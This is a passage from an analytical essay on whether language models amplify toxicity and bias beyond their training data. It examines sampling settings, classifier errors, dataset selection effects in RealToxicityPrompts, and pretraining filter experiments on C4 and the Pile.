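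Position within a document matters too. The baseline passages came from anywhere in a document, but most unprompted samples imitate openings. The 0.6% that Rae's team found for whole documents may be a better baseline, because it is roughly a rate for openings if Perspective's limit of 501 characters (about 120 tokens) already applied in 2021. The share for the three smallest models is also 0.6%, and Gopher's is only a third lower.

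A different baseline would also change the apparent effect of model size. Compared with 0.8%, the two largest models look the least accurate. That is odd if the gap comes from prediction errors, because larger models predict better. If the correct rate after a marker is closer to 0.4%, the two largest models were the most accurate.

### What nucleus sampling removes

Truncation tends to remove insults after a neutral opening, so it would lower the toxic share even against a perfect baseline. If half of the samples that would have been toxic depend on a word that truncation discards, the toxic share falls by roughly half.

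In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) varied the cutoff for CTRL and for a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Each model continued 5,000 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum, generating up to 200 tokens per prompt. Average toxicity stayed flat until the cutoff reached 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for CTRL, then rose at higher cutoffs. When the models continued 5,000 highly toxic prompts, raising the cutoff made the text less toxic, because toxic words were already among the most likely. DeepMind used a cutoff of 90% for Gopher, the point where GPT-2's toxicity starts to rise, so sampling from Gopher's full distribution would probably have produced more toxic text. The size of the increase is unknown, since Gopher is a different model and was not given story prompts.

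Xu's team also concluded that language models amplify toxicity, which seems to contradict DeepMind's conclusion. When they limited GPT-2 to the ten most likely tokens at each step, its stories had a mean toxicity score of 0.216, while 5,000 passages from its training data averaged 0.133. But the stories followed prompts such as one about a god who hunts other gods, while the training passages came from all kinds of web pages. This compares a conditional frequency with an overall one. A fair baseline would be stories that people on the forum wrote for the same prompts.

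In a more informative measurement, they compared the average probability that GPT-2 gives each token with that token's frequency in the training data. The two correlated at 0.96, but GPT-2's distribution was flatter, so rare words, rude or otherwise, got somewhat more probability than they should. With full sampling, this error would raise toxicity. Nucleus sampling removes much of the excess, along with some rare words that belong in the text.

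The sampling method can greatly change measured rates. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, sentence openings about people from various groups, such as "The man worked as". They generated 100 sentences per opening at each setting and counted those that portrayed the group negatively. As they raised the nucleus cutoff, GPT-Neo's share of such sentences rose from 14.2% to 34.9% for Christians and from 37.6% to 45.5% for atheists. Raising the temperature had a similar effect on GPT-2, whose share rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men.

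More varied text was also more negative, with correlations above 0.83 for every sampling method, partly because wider sampling produced more words from a list of 4,783 negative ones. Dhamala's team had no training-text baseline and measured negativity instead of toxicity. Their highest cutoff was 90%, so they did not measure the step from DeepMind's setting to full sampling. Still, the same model produced more than twice as much negative text about one group after a change in a setting that several earlier studies of bias had not reported.

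### Length and classifier errors

Differences in length probably contributed little to the gap. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a bilingual base model, reports that Perspective's scores seem to rise with sentence length, so a model that writes shorter passages would get lower toxicity scores. But Rae's team capped both the generated and the training passages at 100 tokens. Most web pages are much longer than that, so an accurate model should seldom end a sample early.

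Cutting text at a fixed number of tokens can make harmless text score as toxic. Welbl and colleagues noticed that the cut sometimes splits a word and leaves a rude fragment, such as "ass" from "assistant". Their own C4 model, scored on 20-token samples, had an unprompted toxicity probability of 0.16. The C4 model of the same size in the Gopher study, scored on longer text without unfinished sentences, had 0.12. Split words may account for some of that difference, but they can't explain why Gopher scored lower than its training text, because the Gopher team removed unfinished sentences from both.

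False positives matter more because the rates are so low. If Perspective wrongly flags 0.3% of all passages in both sets, the true rates are 0.5% for the training text and 0.1% for Gopher, a fivefold difference instead of the reported twofold one. False positives may also be more common in one set. Rae's team suspect that code scores high partly because Jigsaw never designed Perspective for it. Code makes up 3% of the training text, so wrongly flagging 5% of code passages would add 0.15 percentage points to that text's rate. Only about 1% of documents open with code, so a neutral predictor's unprompted samples would contain fewer of these false positives.

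Human ratings partly support Perspective's toxicity scores. Welbl's team had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from their C4 model. The higher Perspective's score, the more often raters called the text toxic, although they agreed with each other only moderately. Human ratings and Perspective scores tended to agree better on longer continuations, which suggests that the scores are more reliable for DeepMind's 100-token passages than for Gehman's 20-token ones. However, the raters judged text written after prompts, and their ratings don't show how many of Gopher's 100 or so toxic samples were false alarms.

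### A preference for mild text

The toxicity scores would also be lower if the model really did tilt towards milder text than its training data, and training would do little to prevent this. By the formula for the loss a tilt adds, writing toxic passages 0.4% of the time instead of 0.8% adds about 0.0016 nats per 100-token passage.

The way the scores fell is some evidence against an aversion to toxic text in particular. Toxic passages are so rare that replacing half of them with ordinary ones would lower the mean score by less than 0.004. The mean actually fell by 0.023, so most of the fall came from passages below the toxic threshold. The median also fell, from 0.068 to 0.055. A general preference for bland text could explain this, but so could a mixture with fewer novels or a sampling method that avoids unusual words, and both of those were present regardless of Gopher's preferences. After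 abusive prompts, larger models also wrote more toxic continuations than smaller ones, which fits poorly with an aversion that applied everywhere.

As a control, researchers could choose several harmless topics that each appear in about 0.8% of training passages, perhaps chess or beekeeping, and measure how often they appear in the model's samples. If those topics were also half as common in the samples, the low toxic share would need no explanation specific to toxicity. If only the toxic share fell, and it stayed low under full sampling and with a baseline of document openings, a tilt away from toxic text would be much more plausible.

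### Rare sentences in an invented language

Experiments on artificial languages suggest that models would reproduce rare text of any kind less accurately. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun and colleagues made a language in which every sentence has a known probability. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They drew a million sentences from it, trained new models on these, and tested them on 500,000 fresh sentences. Some of the new models were also versions of GPT-2, so the task should have been easier for them than learning English.

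The new models gave most of the fresh sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. Some shortfall is a mathematical certainty. Write $p$ for the true distribution and $q$ for the model. Averaged over sentences from the language, the error in log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\ln q(x) - \ln p(x)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le 0$$

The quantity on the right is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect model and negative for any other. The more informative results are that rare sentences lost the most probability and that common sentences did not gain it.

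The models gave the probability missing from real sentences to nonsense ones. LeBrun's team made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The medium-sized GPT-2 gave heavily damaged sentences far more probability than they had in the language. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the shortfall for real sentences, but the improvement levelled off. Models also did worse on languages whose next words were more predictable.

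These errors concern single sentences, and a category such as insults contains a huge number of sentences. A model could underestimate the probability of every new insult and still write insults at the right rate, if enough of the missing probability went to garbled insults. But nucleus sampling discards much of the garbled text and gives its probability to likelier words. Underestimation and nucleus sampling together should make all rare content scarcer, including rare kinds of kindness. They may have contributed to Gopher's low toxic share, but how much is uncertain, because LeBrun's models were far smaller than Gopher and the language they were trained on was probably less structured than English.

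### Drift in longer passages

Errors also build up as a model generates text. Braverman and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each step. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 on its own long generations. Perplexity rose from 28.1 to 34.7 for a smaller model of the same general design, trained on news, and from 58.3 to 93.1 for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

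Very small errors are enough to cause this. Braverman's team describe a model that predicts perfectly except that, at each word, it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is one in 1,000 and the text is 1,000 words long, the model's average error per word is tiny, but about 37% of the words it writes would be random.

They corrected the drift with the same kind of reweighting that the first section applied to harm. Their version makes each candidate word more or less likely depending on how unsure the model would be about the word after it. Looking one word ahead approximates the exact correction, which requires a sum over every possible text. A single number sets the strength of the correction, and they chose the value that gave the lowest loss on human text. The correction lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's long generations by almost 20 points. It also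 made samples from a news model more concise and more coherent from one sentence to the next.

Drift probably did not cause Gopher's low scores. Passages of 100 tokens are too short for much drift, and drift adds improbable words, whereas Gopher's samples seem to have had too few of them.

The newer base models that Cao and colleagues tested in 2025 drifted about as much on prose whatever their size, but on computer code the larger models drifted less. Code has fewer rare tokens to cause drift, and their theory predicts that a thousand times as much data would cut the error on code tenfold.

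The small improvement on prose came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are newer than Llama 2 and Pythia. Cao's team suggest that the newer models benefited from a late stage of pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. They also found that about the same reduction in temperature removed the excess randomness in small and large models. This may help explain why size mattered so little for Gopher's family. If models of every size give similar probability to unlikely words, the same nucleus cutoff will remove similar amounts of toxic text.

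Post-training, like truncated sampling, made the models worse at predicting human text. Cao's team prove that this decline is avoidable in principle. A model can remove the excess randomness without raising its loss if it has an accurate forecast of how random the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate forecaster for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

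### Models with public training data

Repeating DeepMind's comparison on a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo, could settle most of the questions about the baseline. Researchers could draw unprompted samples from the model's full distribution, take the first 100 tokens of training documents in the proportions used in training, and score both sets with the same classifier. Sampling again with a 90% cutoff would show how much toxic text the cutoff removes.

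No such repeat seems to have appeared yet. Cao's team included Pythia in their study of randomness, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) used OLMo-1B to study the effect of adding text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data. After Perspective closes, a repeat would need another classifier, but the ratio between generated text and training text would still be informative.

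## Prompted continuations compared with what people wrote

Without a prompt, Gopher's text was no more toxic than its training data. The claim that language models amplify toxicity therefore rests mostly on what they write after a prompt. Developers of several large base models had them finish the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts and plotted the toxicity of the continuations against that of the prompts. Some added a line for the original human endings. In those plots, toxicity rises with the prompt's toxicity far more steeply for models than for people. However, the way Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences for RealToxicityPrompts could produce that pattern even if the models predicted perfectly.

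### How closely models follow a prompt

Rae and colleagues found that models in the Gopher family wrote more toxic continuations after more toxic prompts, and that this effect was stronger in larger models. The continuations still scored lower for toxicity than the prompts. Neither result suggests that the models depart from the frequencies in their training data. If abuse tends to follow abuse in that data, the effect should be stronger in larger models, because they are better at distinguishing polite prompts from abusive ones and predicting what follows. Continuations written by people would also score lower than very toxic prompts, because the text that follows an extreme passage is usually milder.

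Training data affects how often a model writes toxic continuations. Meta's OPT-175B wrote them more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and OPT's developers suspected that the cause was the unmoderated social media discussions in its training text. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would also write more abuse if trained on such discussions.

In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models on web documents in 17 languages. They cut each document in half, so their prompts averaged about 400 tokens instead of 12. The correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.49 for models trained further on preferences between answers, so post-training seems to weaken the link.

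In Pythia, a family of base models trained on the same data, the average toxicity of continuations rose with model size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. The rise could also be because larger models match the prompt more closely. Toxic prompts are far more common in the test than on the web, so closer matching raises average toxicity.

A correlation of 0.65 shows amplification only if the two halves of ordinary documents are less closely related than that. The documents in this test can't show whether this is the case, because Jain's team also picked them by toxicity.

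In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) plotted the toxicity of model and human continuations against the toxicity of the prompts. GLaM, a Google base model with 1.2 trillion parameters, wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, and their toxicity closely followed that of the prompts. The human continuations were relatively toxic after clean prompts and became slightly less so as the prompts became more toxic. Du's team took this difference as a sign that models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts, for example when they repeat phrases from them. But they also warned that the human continuations had high toxicity after clean prompts because of how the dataset was built. Google later plotted PaLM and human continuations together in the same way.

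### Why the human endings mislead

Gehman and colleagues selected whole sentences for their four toxicity bands and then cut each sentence in half, so if a sentence from a toxic band has a clean opening, its ending is probably toxic.

Suppose each half of an ordinary sentence is toxic 5% of the time, independently of the other half. A sentence counts as toxic if either half is. Out of 10,000 sentences, 475 are toxic only in the first half, 475 only in the second half, 25 in both and 9,025 in neither. To build a dataset that is half toxic, a researcher keeps all 975 toxic sentences and 975 of the 9,025 clean ones.

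All 475 clean openings with toxic endings remain, but the total number of clean openings has fallen from 9,500 to 1,450, so people appear to have written toxic endings after 33% of clean prompts. They wrote toxic endings after 5% of toxic prompts (25 of 500). A perfect predictor trained on ordinary text writes a toxic ending 5% of the time after either kind of prompt.

In real text, toxic openings are more likely than other openings to be followed by toxic endings. A more realistic version of the example therefore has toxic endings follow 22% of toxic openings, while the overall rate for each half stays at 5%. The table shows both versions.

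| Assumption | Prompt | Toxic endings in ordinary text, and from a perfect predictor | Toxic human endings in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves are independent | Clean | 5% | 33% |
| Halves are independent | Toxic | 5% | 5% |
| Toxicity clusters | Clean | 4% | 30% |
| Toxicity clusters | Toxic | 22% | 22% |

With clustering, the human line falls from 30% to 22% while the perfect predictor's line rises from 4% to 22%. This pattern resembles the plot for GLaM, even though the predictor in the example doesn't amplify anything.

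The example also fits the real dataset, in which Gehman's team found a correlation of −0.08 between the toxicity of the prompts and that of their human endings. The example gives −0.28 with independent halves and −0.08 with clustering. The comparison is loose, because Gehman's team correlated scores and the example uses yes-or-no labels. But a correlation near zero in a dataset built this way suggests that toxic openings and toxic endings go together in ordinary text.

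### After toxic prompts

The selection mainly distorts the results for human endings after clean prompts. In both versions of the example, the human endings after toxic prompts match ordinary text, because the dataset keeps every sentence with a toxic half. The real dataset, however, takes as many sentences from the most toxic band as from the band below, although extremely toxic sentences are presumably rarer on the web. Its human endings after toxic prompts are therefore, if anything, more toxic than in ordinary text.

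This means GLaM may amplify toxicity. Human endings in the dataset have an average toxicity score of 0.38. If GLaM's continuations are about as toxic as their prompts when those prompts score 0.8 or 0.9, they are more toxic than the human endings for the same prompts, and the selection effect can't explain the difference.

Several features of the test could have raised GLaM's toxicity scores relative to the human endings. GLaM wrote up to 100 tokens, while the human endings average 12, so it had more room for an insult. Du's team sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and this truncation tends to raise toxicity once rude words are among the most likely. Also, when a harmless word in the prompt is wrongly flagged as toxic, a model that repeats the word can be wrongly flagged too.

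The model also receives the half-sentence without the surrounding text. An insult in the middle of a news report may be a quotation, and the reporter will probably return to a neutral tone. A document that opens with the same insult is more likely to be a rant.

A preference for cruelty that multiplied the odds of harm everywhere would raise toxicity after clean prompts as well as toxic ones. Doubling the odds would raise the 4% in the example to about 8% and the 22% to about 36%. The rise after clean prompts wouldn't be visible in the plots, because the human line there is several times too high.

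### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use randomly chosen passages from the kind of text the model was trained on, but held out of training so that the model can't reproduce the real endings from memory. The model would continue each opening to the length of the human ending by sampling from its full distribution, and the same classifier would score both endings.

Selecting texts by their endings biases the comparison between the person's continuation and the model's. Researchers could still collect plenty of toxic prompts by scoring only the openings, which favours neither because both continue from the same opening.

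Reweighting could also correct the existing dataset. If the team that built it knows each band's share of all sentences, it can weight each sentence in proportion to that share. In the version with independent halves, this brings the human rate after clean prompts from 33% back down to 5%.

The test would have to be fairly large because each opening has only one human ending, so a conditional frequency has to be estimated by averaging over many similar openings. Reliably distinguishing a toxicity rate of 5% from one of 6% would take roughly 8,000 human endings and as many from the model. No study of a base model seems to have met all these conditions, but a few have met some of them.

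### The nearest attempts

Ennen, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese*, ran the comparison on a Chinese translation of RealToxicityPrompts and on comments from the trending section of Dcard, a Taiwanese forum. They did not select the Dcard comments for toxicity, and they split each one at its first punctuation mark or line break, which left 231 usable pairs. The models they tested included the 1.1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM, a multilingual base model.

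On the translated prompts, the models were again much more sensitive to the prompt's toxicity than people were. On the forum comments, the human endings also became more toxic as the openings did, and they were more toxic than the models' endings. Both tests used the same models and classifier. The selection of sentences may have weakened the human trend on the translated prompts, which would explain the difference, but the type of text also changed.

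The models' lower toxicity is weaker evidence. With 231 comments, a few insults could move the trend line. BLOOM's training data also included little text of this kind. Ennen's team estimate that it contained about 150 million tokens of Traditional Chinese, nearly all from Wikipedia, and a neutral predictor trained on an encyclopedia should produce less toxic text than forum users do. The models' continuations were also limited to 32 tokens, and the team suspect that toxicity in these comments tends to come near the end.

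*BOLD* is much larger, with 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences. It selects sentences that mention particular people, professions or beliefs, without regard to toxicity, and compares each model's output with the original text. Fewer than 0.5% of texts from any source were toxic. GPT-2's output was more toxic than the Wikipedia text, as was CTRL's when its control code specified Reddit posts. CTRL's output was less toxic than both of these when the code specified Wikipedia.

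They also used a classifier of "regard", which estimates whether a text describes a person positively or negatively. It captures some prosocial content that toxicity scores don't measure. For prompts about male actors, the classifier rated 7.4% of the Wikipedia text negative and 37.8% positive, compared with 7.3% and 35.9% of the text CTRL generated under the Wikipedia code. The results for actresses were similarly close. A neutral predictor would produce about the same results.

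For prompts about African Americans, however, the negative share rose from 13.8% in Wikipedia to 25.0% in CTRL's text, and for European Americans it rose from 12.5% to 25.1%. The increase was almost the same for both groups, so hostility to one group doesn't explain it. CTRL may have lacked context, because each prompt was six to nine words from somewhere in an article, presented as the beginning. The classifier may also have mislabeled generated text. Neither explanation has been tested, and both problems should also have affected the prompts about actors. The increase remains the clearest sign of excess negativity in these comparisons.

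Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, studied replies in 2,000 Reddit threads. Crowd workers judged 389 of GPT-3's replies and 179 of DialoGPT's offensive. DialoGPT is a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit threads, after its developers had removed many offensive ones. People's replies were offensive more often than either model's, but the team had chosen half of the threads because a classifier flagged the last comment as offensive, which inflates the human rate.

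Their measure of agreement is more useful, because a reply can endorse an insult without containing a rude word. People agreed with 42% of offensive comments and 13% of safe ones. The team suggest this is because Reddit users seldom answer an offensive comment unless they share its view. An automated analysis of 5 million threads also found that people were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to do so. They had learned to favor offensive comments, but less strongly than people do, which looks more like a blurring of the human pattern than an amplification of it.

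More recently, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine models imitate real users' replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained classifiers to tell the imitations from the originals. Toxicity was among the classifiers' most useful features for almost every model, but this doesn't show whether the models' replies were more or less toxic than the users'. Base models were harder to tell from people than instruction-tuned ones. The prompts described each user's personality and asked for a reply in that style, so the study tested imitation more than plain continuation.

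### The broader case for amplification

Models might exaggerate more than toxicity. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that models amplify human bias. They write that studies typically find stronger effects in model output than in the training data or the people who produced it. If that held for base models, it would seriously undermine the view that they are neutral predictors.

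In one example from Marin-Llobet and colleagues, researchers gave several models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and sentenced them to death more often. The stereotypes behind these judgments were harsher than anything people now willingly say. Other examples include exaggerated biases in moral decisions, judgments of character from faces, and stereotyped pictures from image generators. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also point to biases that seem to have no source in the training data, such as a preference for text written by language models and prejudices against invented social groups.

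Much of this evidence doesn't bear on base models. The cited cognitive dissonance experiments used GPT-4o, a post-trained assistant, and the pictures came from a text-to-image system. The commentary doesn't sort its evidence by training stage, but it calls on developers to release checkpoints from successive stages so that researchers can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

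Comparing a model with people who answer a survey or take part in an experiment does not show whether it matches its training text. That text includes old books and anonymous posts whose authors expressed prejudices that few survey respondents would admit to, so a model can match the text exactly and still be more prejudiced than today's respondents.

Post-training can produce amplification on its own. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models further on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the majority group more strongly than the training answers did. The effect remained when the team used the full distribution of answers,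 so it didn't come only from always taking the most likely answer, which would exaggerate a majority automatically. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

These models started as base models, but the exaggeration appeared after further training, so it isn't evidence that pretraining has the same effect. It is still a problem for the theory that models match training frequencies. One of the five training procedures used only supervised fine-tuning, which normally minimises the same log loss as pretraining, and it produced some of the strongest amplification. The training material was narrow, with at most 200 questions per pair of groups and 25 rewordings of each question used, whereas pretraining covers vastly more contexts. Even so, the result shows that minimising log loss in practice does not guarantee matching proportions.

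### Matching prompts to training contexts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) looked more closely at the image generators in the commentary's list. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, they studied Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions are public. They asked it for pictures of people in 62 occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in training images whose captions named that occupation.

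Amplification here means the increase in distance from an even split between men and women. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated images, the distance grows from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average across all occupations was 12.57 points.

But about 60% of captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did. Captions stated it more often when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, they did so for 68% of the pictures of women and 30% of the pictures of men. A model asked for "a mechanic" should therefore match the pictures whose captions don't mention gender, which show a smaller share of women than all pictures of mechanics do. Among training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

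Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively closer to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

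Almost 95% of the apparent amplification disappeared when the prompts were the same kind of text as the training data. This is another example of the difference between overall and conditional frequency, and here researchers could look up the training data.

The finding may not apply to toxic text, since image generators work differently and a gender ratio is easier to measure than cruelty. Some amplification also remained with the original prompts. For "A portrait photo of" followed by an occupation, it was still 8.72 points after both corrections, compared with 1.11 for the prompt about faces. The remaining gap could come from differences in wording that the matching missed, or from the model itself.

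## Pretraining runs that change the share of toxic text

Researchers can test more directly whether training text determines what a model writes by changing the text and training again. They can keep the prompts, classifier and sampling method the same, so errors from these affect every model similarly and partly cancel in comparisons between models. Several teams have tried this with toxic text, either adding it to the training data or removing it.

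### GPT-2 after more training

Gehman and colleagues ranked OpenWebText pages by toxicity score and took roughly the top 2% and the bottom 2%, about 150,000 documents each, with mean scores of 0.59 and 0.02. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on each set for three passes. The table gives the toxicity probabilities and the rate per sample calculated from the unprompted figures.

| Version of GPT-2 | Unprompted | Implied rate per sample | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
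|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Trained further on toxic pages | 0.93 | 10.1% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Trained further on clean pages | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Without a prompt, the first retrained version wrote toxic text about 27 times as often as the second. A tenth of its samples were toxic, although nearly every document in its new training set had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Its output may still match the training data, because a toxic page can consist mostly of harmless 20-token passages.

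The version trained on clean pages still wrote toxic text after toxic prompts fairly often, in at least 3.5% of samples. Gehman's team suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient and so harder to unlearn. A simpler possibility is that training on the cleanest 2% of web pages does little to change how the model continues abusive text, because those pages contain hardly any of it. The model would then largely keep the predictions it had already learned from 8 million documents.

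Training on either the toxic or the clean pages barely changed overall loss. On held-out text from GPT-2's original corpus, perplexity rose from 18.04 to 18.53 after the toxic pages and to 18.57 after the clean ones, an increase of about 0.03 nats per token in each case.

### What mirroring predicts

If a model mirrors its data, adding toxic text should make it more toxic, but not in proportion to the amount added. The prompt gives the model evidence about which part of the corpus it is continuing. Suppose a toxic source supplies a share $s$ of the training text, and a certain prompt is $L$ times as likely to occur in that source as in the rest. By Bayes' rule, a neutral predictor should continue the prompt in the manner of the toxic source with probability

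$$w = \frac{sL}{sL + 1 - s}$$

Its rate of toxic continuations is then $(1-w)\,r_0 + w\,r_1$, where $r_0$ is the rate after that prompt in the rest of the corpus and $r_1$ is the rate in the toxic source.

With $s$ at 10%, $w$ is 10% for a prompt that is equally common in both sources, 53% for one that is ten times as common in the toxic source, and 1% for one that is ten times rarer there. Doubling $s$ to 20% raises these figures to 20%, 71% and 2%. As $s$ increases, toxic output should therefore rise steeply and then level off for prompts that resemble the toxic source, but hardly change for prompts that don't.

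### Filtering C4 and the Pile

Developers more often remove toxic text than add it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of two public corpora: C4, without its usual "bad words" filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, research papers and code. They scored each document's toxicity with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. In one run, they instead removed the least toxic documents.

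They then sampled 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, choosing each token from the 40 most likely. They also sampled 50 continuations for each prompt in a set about gender, race and religion. For these identity prompts, they report the average share of continuations that were toxic, which is easier to interpret than a toxicity probability.

| Corpus and filter | Data kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic share, identity prompts |
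|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | 0.878 | 0.496 | 4.8% |
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | 0.846 | 0.418 | 3.9% |
| C4, threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.843 | 0.419 | 3.9% |
| C4, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 0.811 | 0.403 | 3.1% |
| C4, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 0.713 | 0.348 | 2.4% |
| C4, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 0.652 | 0.300 | 1.8% |
| C4, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 0.550 | 0.198 | 1.2% |
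| C4, "bad words" list | 78.6% | 0.747 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| The Pile, unfiltered | 100% | 0.889 | 0.444 | 4.6% |
| The Pile, threshold 0.95 | 99.1% | 0.856 | 0.439 | 4.6% |
| The Pile, threshold 0.9 | 97.4% | 0.804 | 0.419 | 4.0% |
| The Pile, threshold 0.7 | 90.8% | 0.833 | 0.399 | 2.9% |
| The Pile, threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 0.833 | 0.350 | 2.2% |
| The Pile, threshold 0.3 | 60.1% | 0.785 | 0.314 | 2.2% |
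| The Pile, "bad words" list | 70.7% | 0.761 | 0.336 | 2.5% |

Stricter filters generally produced less toxic models. On C4, the strictest one cut the toxic share after identity prompts by more than two thirds.

The identity prompts also allow a rough test of mirroring. If these prompts are equally typical of every kind of document, so that $L$ is 1, the toxic share of a model's output should be the average of the toxic shares that its training documents would produce, weighted by how much text they supply. The effect of removing a band of documents then gives that band's toxic share. For example, documents scoring above 0.9 supply 5.1% of C4, and removing them lowered the toxic share of the output from 3.9% to 3.1%. This implies a toxic share of $(3.9 - 0.949 \times 3.1)/0.051$, or about 19%, for those documents.

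| Toxicity score of documents | Share of C4 | Implied toxic rate | Share of the Pile | Implied toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5.1% | 19% | 2.6% | 27% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 9.1% | 10% | 6.6% | 19% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10.0% | 7% | 10.1% | 8% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15.0% | 4% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| Below 0.3 | 60.8% | 1.2% | 60.1% | 2.2% |

If the models mirror their data, more toxic documents should have higher implied rates. This holds across all bands in C4. In the Pile, the two lowest bands have the same rate, and above a score of 0.5 the rate rises with each band. As a group, the C4 documents above 0.5 have an implied rate of about 10%, close to the unprompted rate of the GPT-2 copy that Gehman's team trained on such pages. The match is partly luck, since the prompts differ and the uncertainty on each measured share is as much as 0.8 percentage points. But one would expect this pattern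 from models that had learned how often short toxic passages occur in each kind of document.

The shares of toxic text in the table are suspiciously high. In the table, 24% of C4 has a toxicity score of 0.5 or above, whereas DeepMind counted 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic. DeepMind used the version of C4 filtered with a list of "bad words", but that explains only part of the difference. The filter removes 21% of the data, so even if everything it removes is toxic, almost 4% of the rest must be toxic too. Toxic documents in C4 are also unusually long, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. Longpre and colleagues may also have scored long documents differently. The implied rates depend on these shares, so the order of the rates is more trustworthy than their size.

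Filtering had much less effect on how the Pile models continued toxic prompts than on how the C4 models did. At a filtering threshold of 0.5, the toxicity probability was 0.833 for the Pile models and 0.652 for the C4 models. One possible reason is that Pile documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4 documents, so a document can contain abusive passages and still score below the threshold. The Pile also includes a collection of Reddit-linked pages much like the one that supplied the prompts, so its models may have been trained on more text like those prompts, or even on the same sentences.

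### The surprise about quality

Longpre's team also filtered C4 for quality, using a classifier Google built for its GLaM and PaLM models. The classifier gives better scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing low-quality pages improved the models' performance on most question-answering tasks but also made their output more toxic.

| Quality filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic share, identity prompts |
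|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0.841 | 0.418 | 3.4% |
| Worst 9% removed | 90.6% | 0.854 | 0.460 | 3.8% |
| Worst 16% removed | 83.9% | 0.863 | 0.440 | 4.2% |
| Worst 27% removed | 73.3% | 0.852 | 0.448 | 4.3% |
| Worst 54% removed | 45.6% | 0.865 | 0.447 | 4.0% |
| Best 27% removed | 73.3% | 0.863 | 0.443 | 4.1% |

The proposed explanation is that quality and toxicity are separate properties of a text. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than documents with low ones. Books are the clearest example, with the most profane and sexual content of any source in the Pile but high quality scores because they are well written. A filter that discards advertisements and garbled pages could therefore increase the share of toxic but well-written text in the corpus.

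The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this explanation, which would predict that removing the best pages makes the model less toxic, when it in fact made the model more toxic. Longpre's team accept that a single scale of quality cannot explain both results. The books are also in the Pile, while the quality experiment used C4, which consists of web pages.

The increase may be partly random. The team trained only one model per setting, so if the unfiltered model happened to be slightly less toxic than usual, every filtered model would look more toxic by comparison, whichever end of the quality scale the filter removed. Two other results suggest that such variation is large enough to matter. The unfiltered C4 model's toxic share after identity prompts is 3.4% in this table but 3.9% in the other, and most of the increase disappears if 3.9% is the baseline. When the team removed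 Wikipedia, which is only 2% of the Pile, the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts rose from 0.454 to 0.494, about as much as the biggest rise from quality filtering. Removing so little text seems unlikely to have that large an effect on continuations of prompts taken from other websites.

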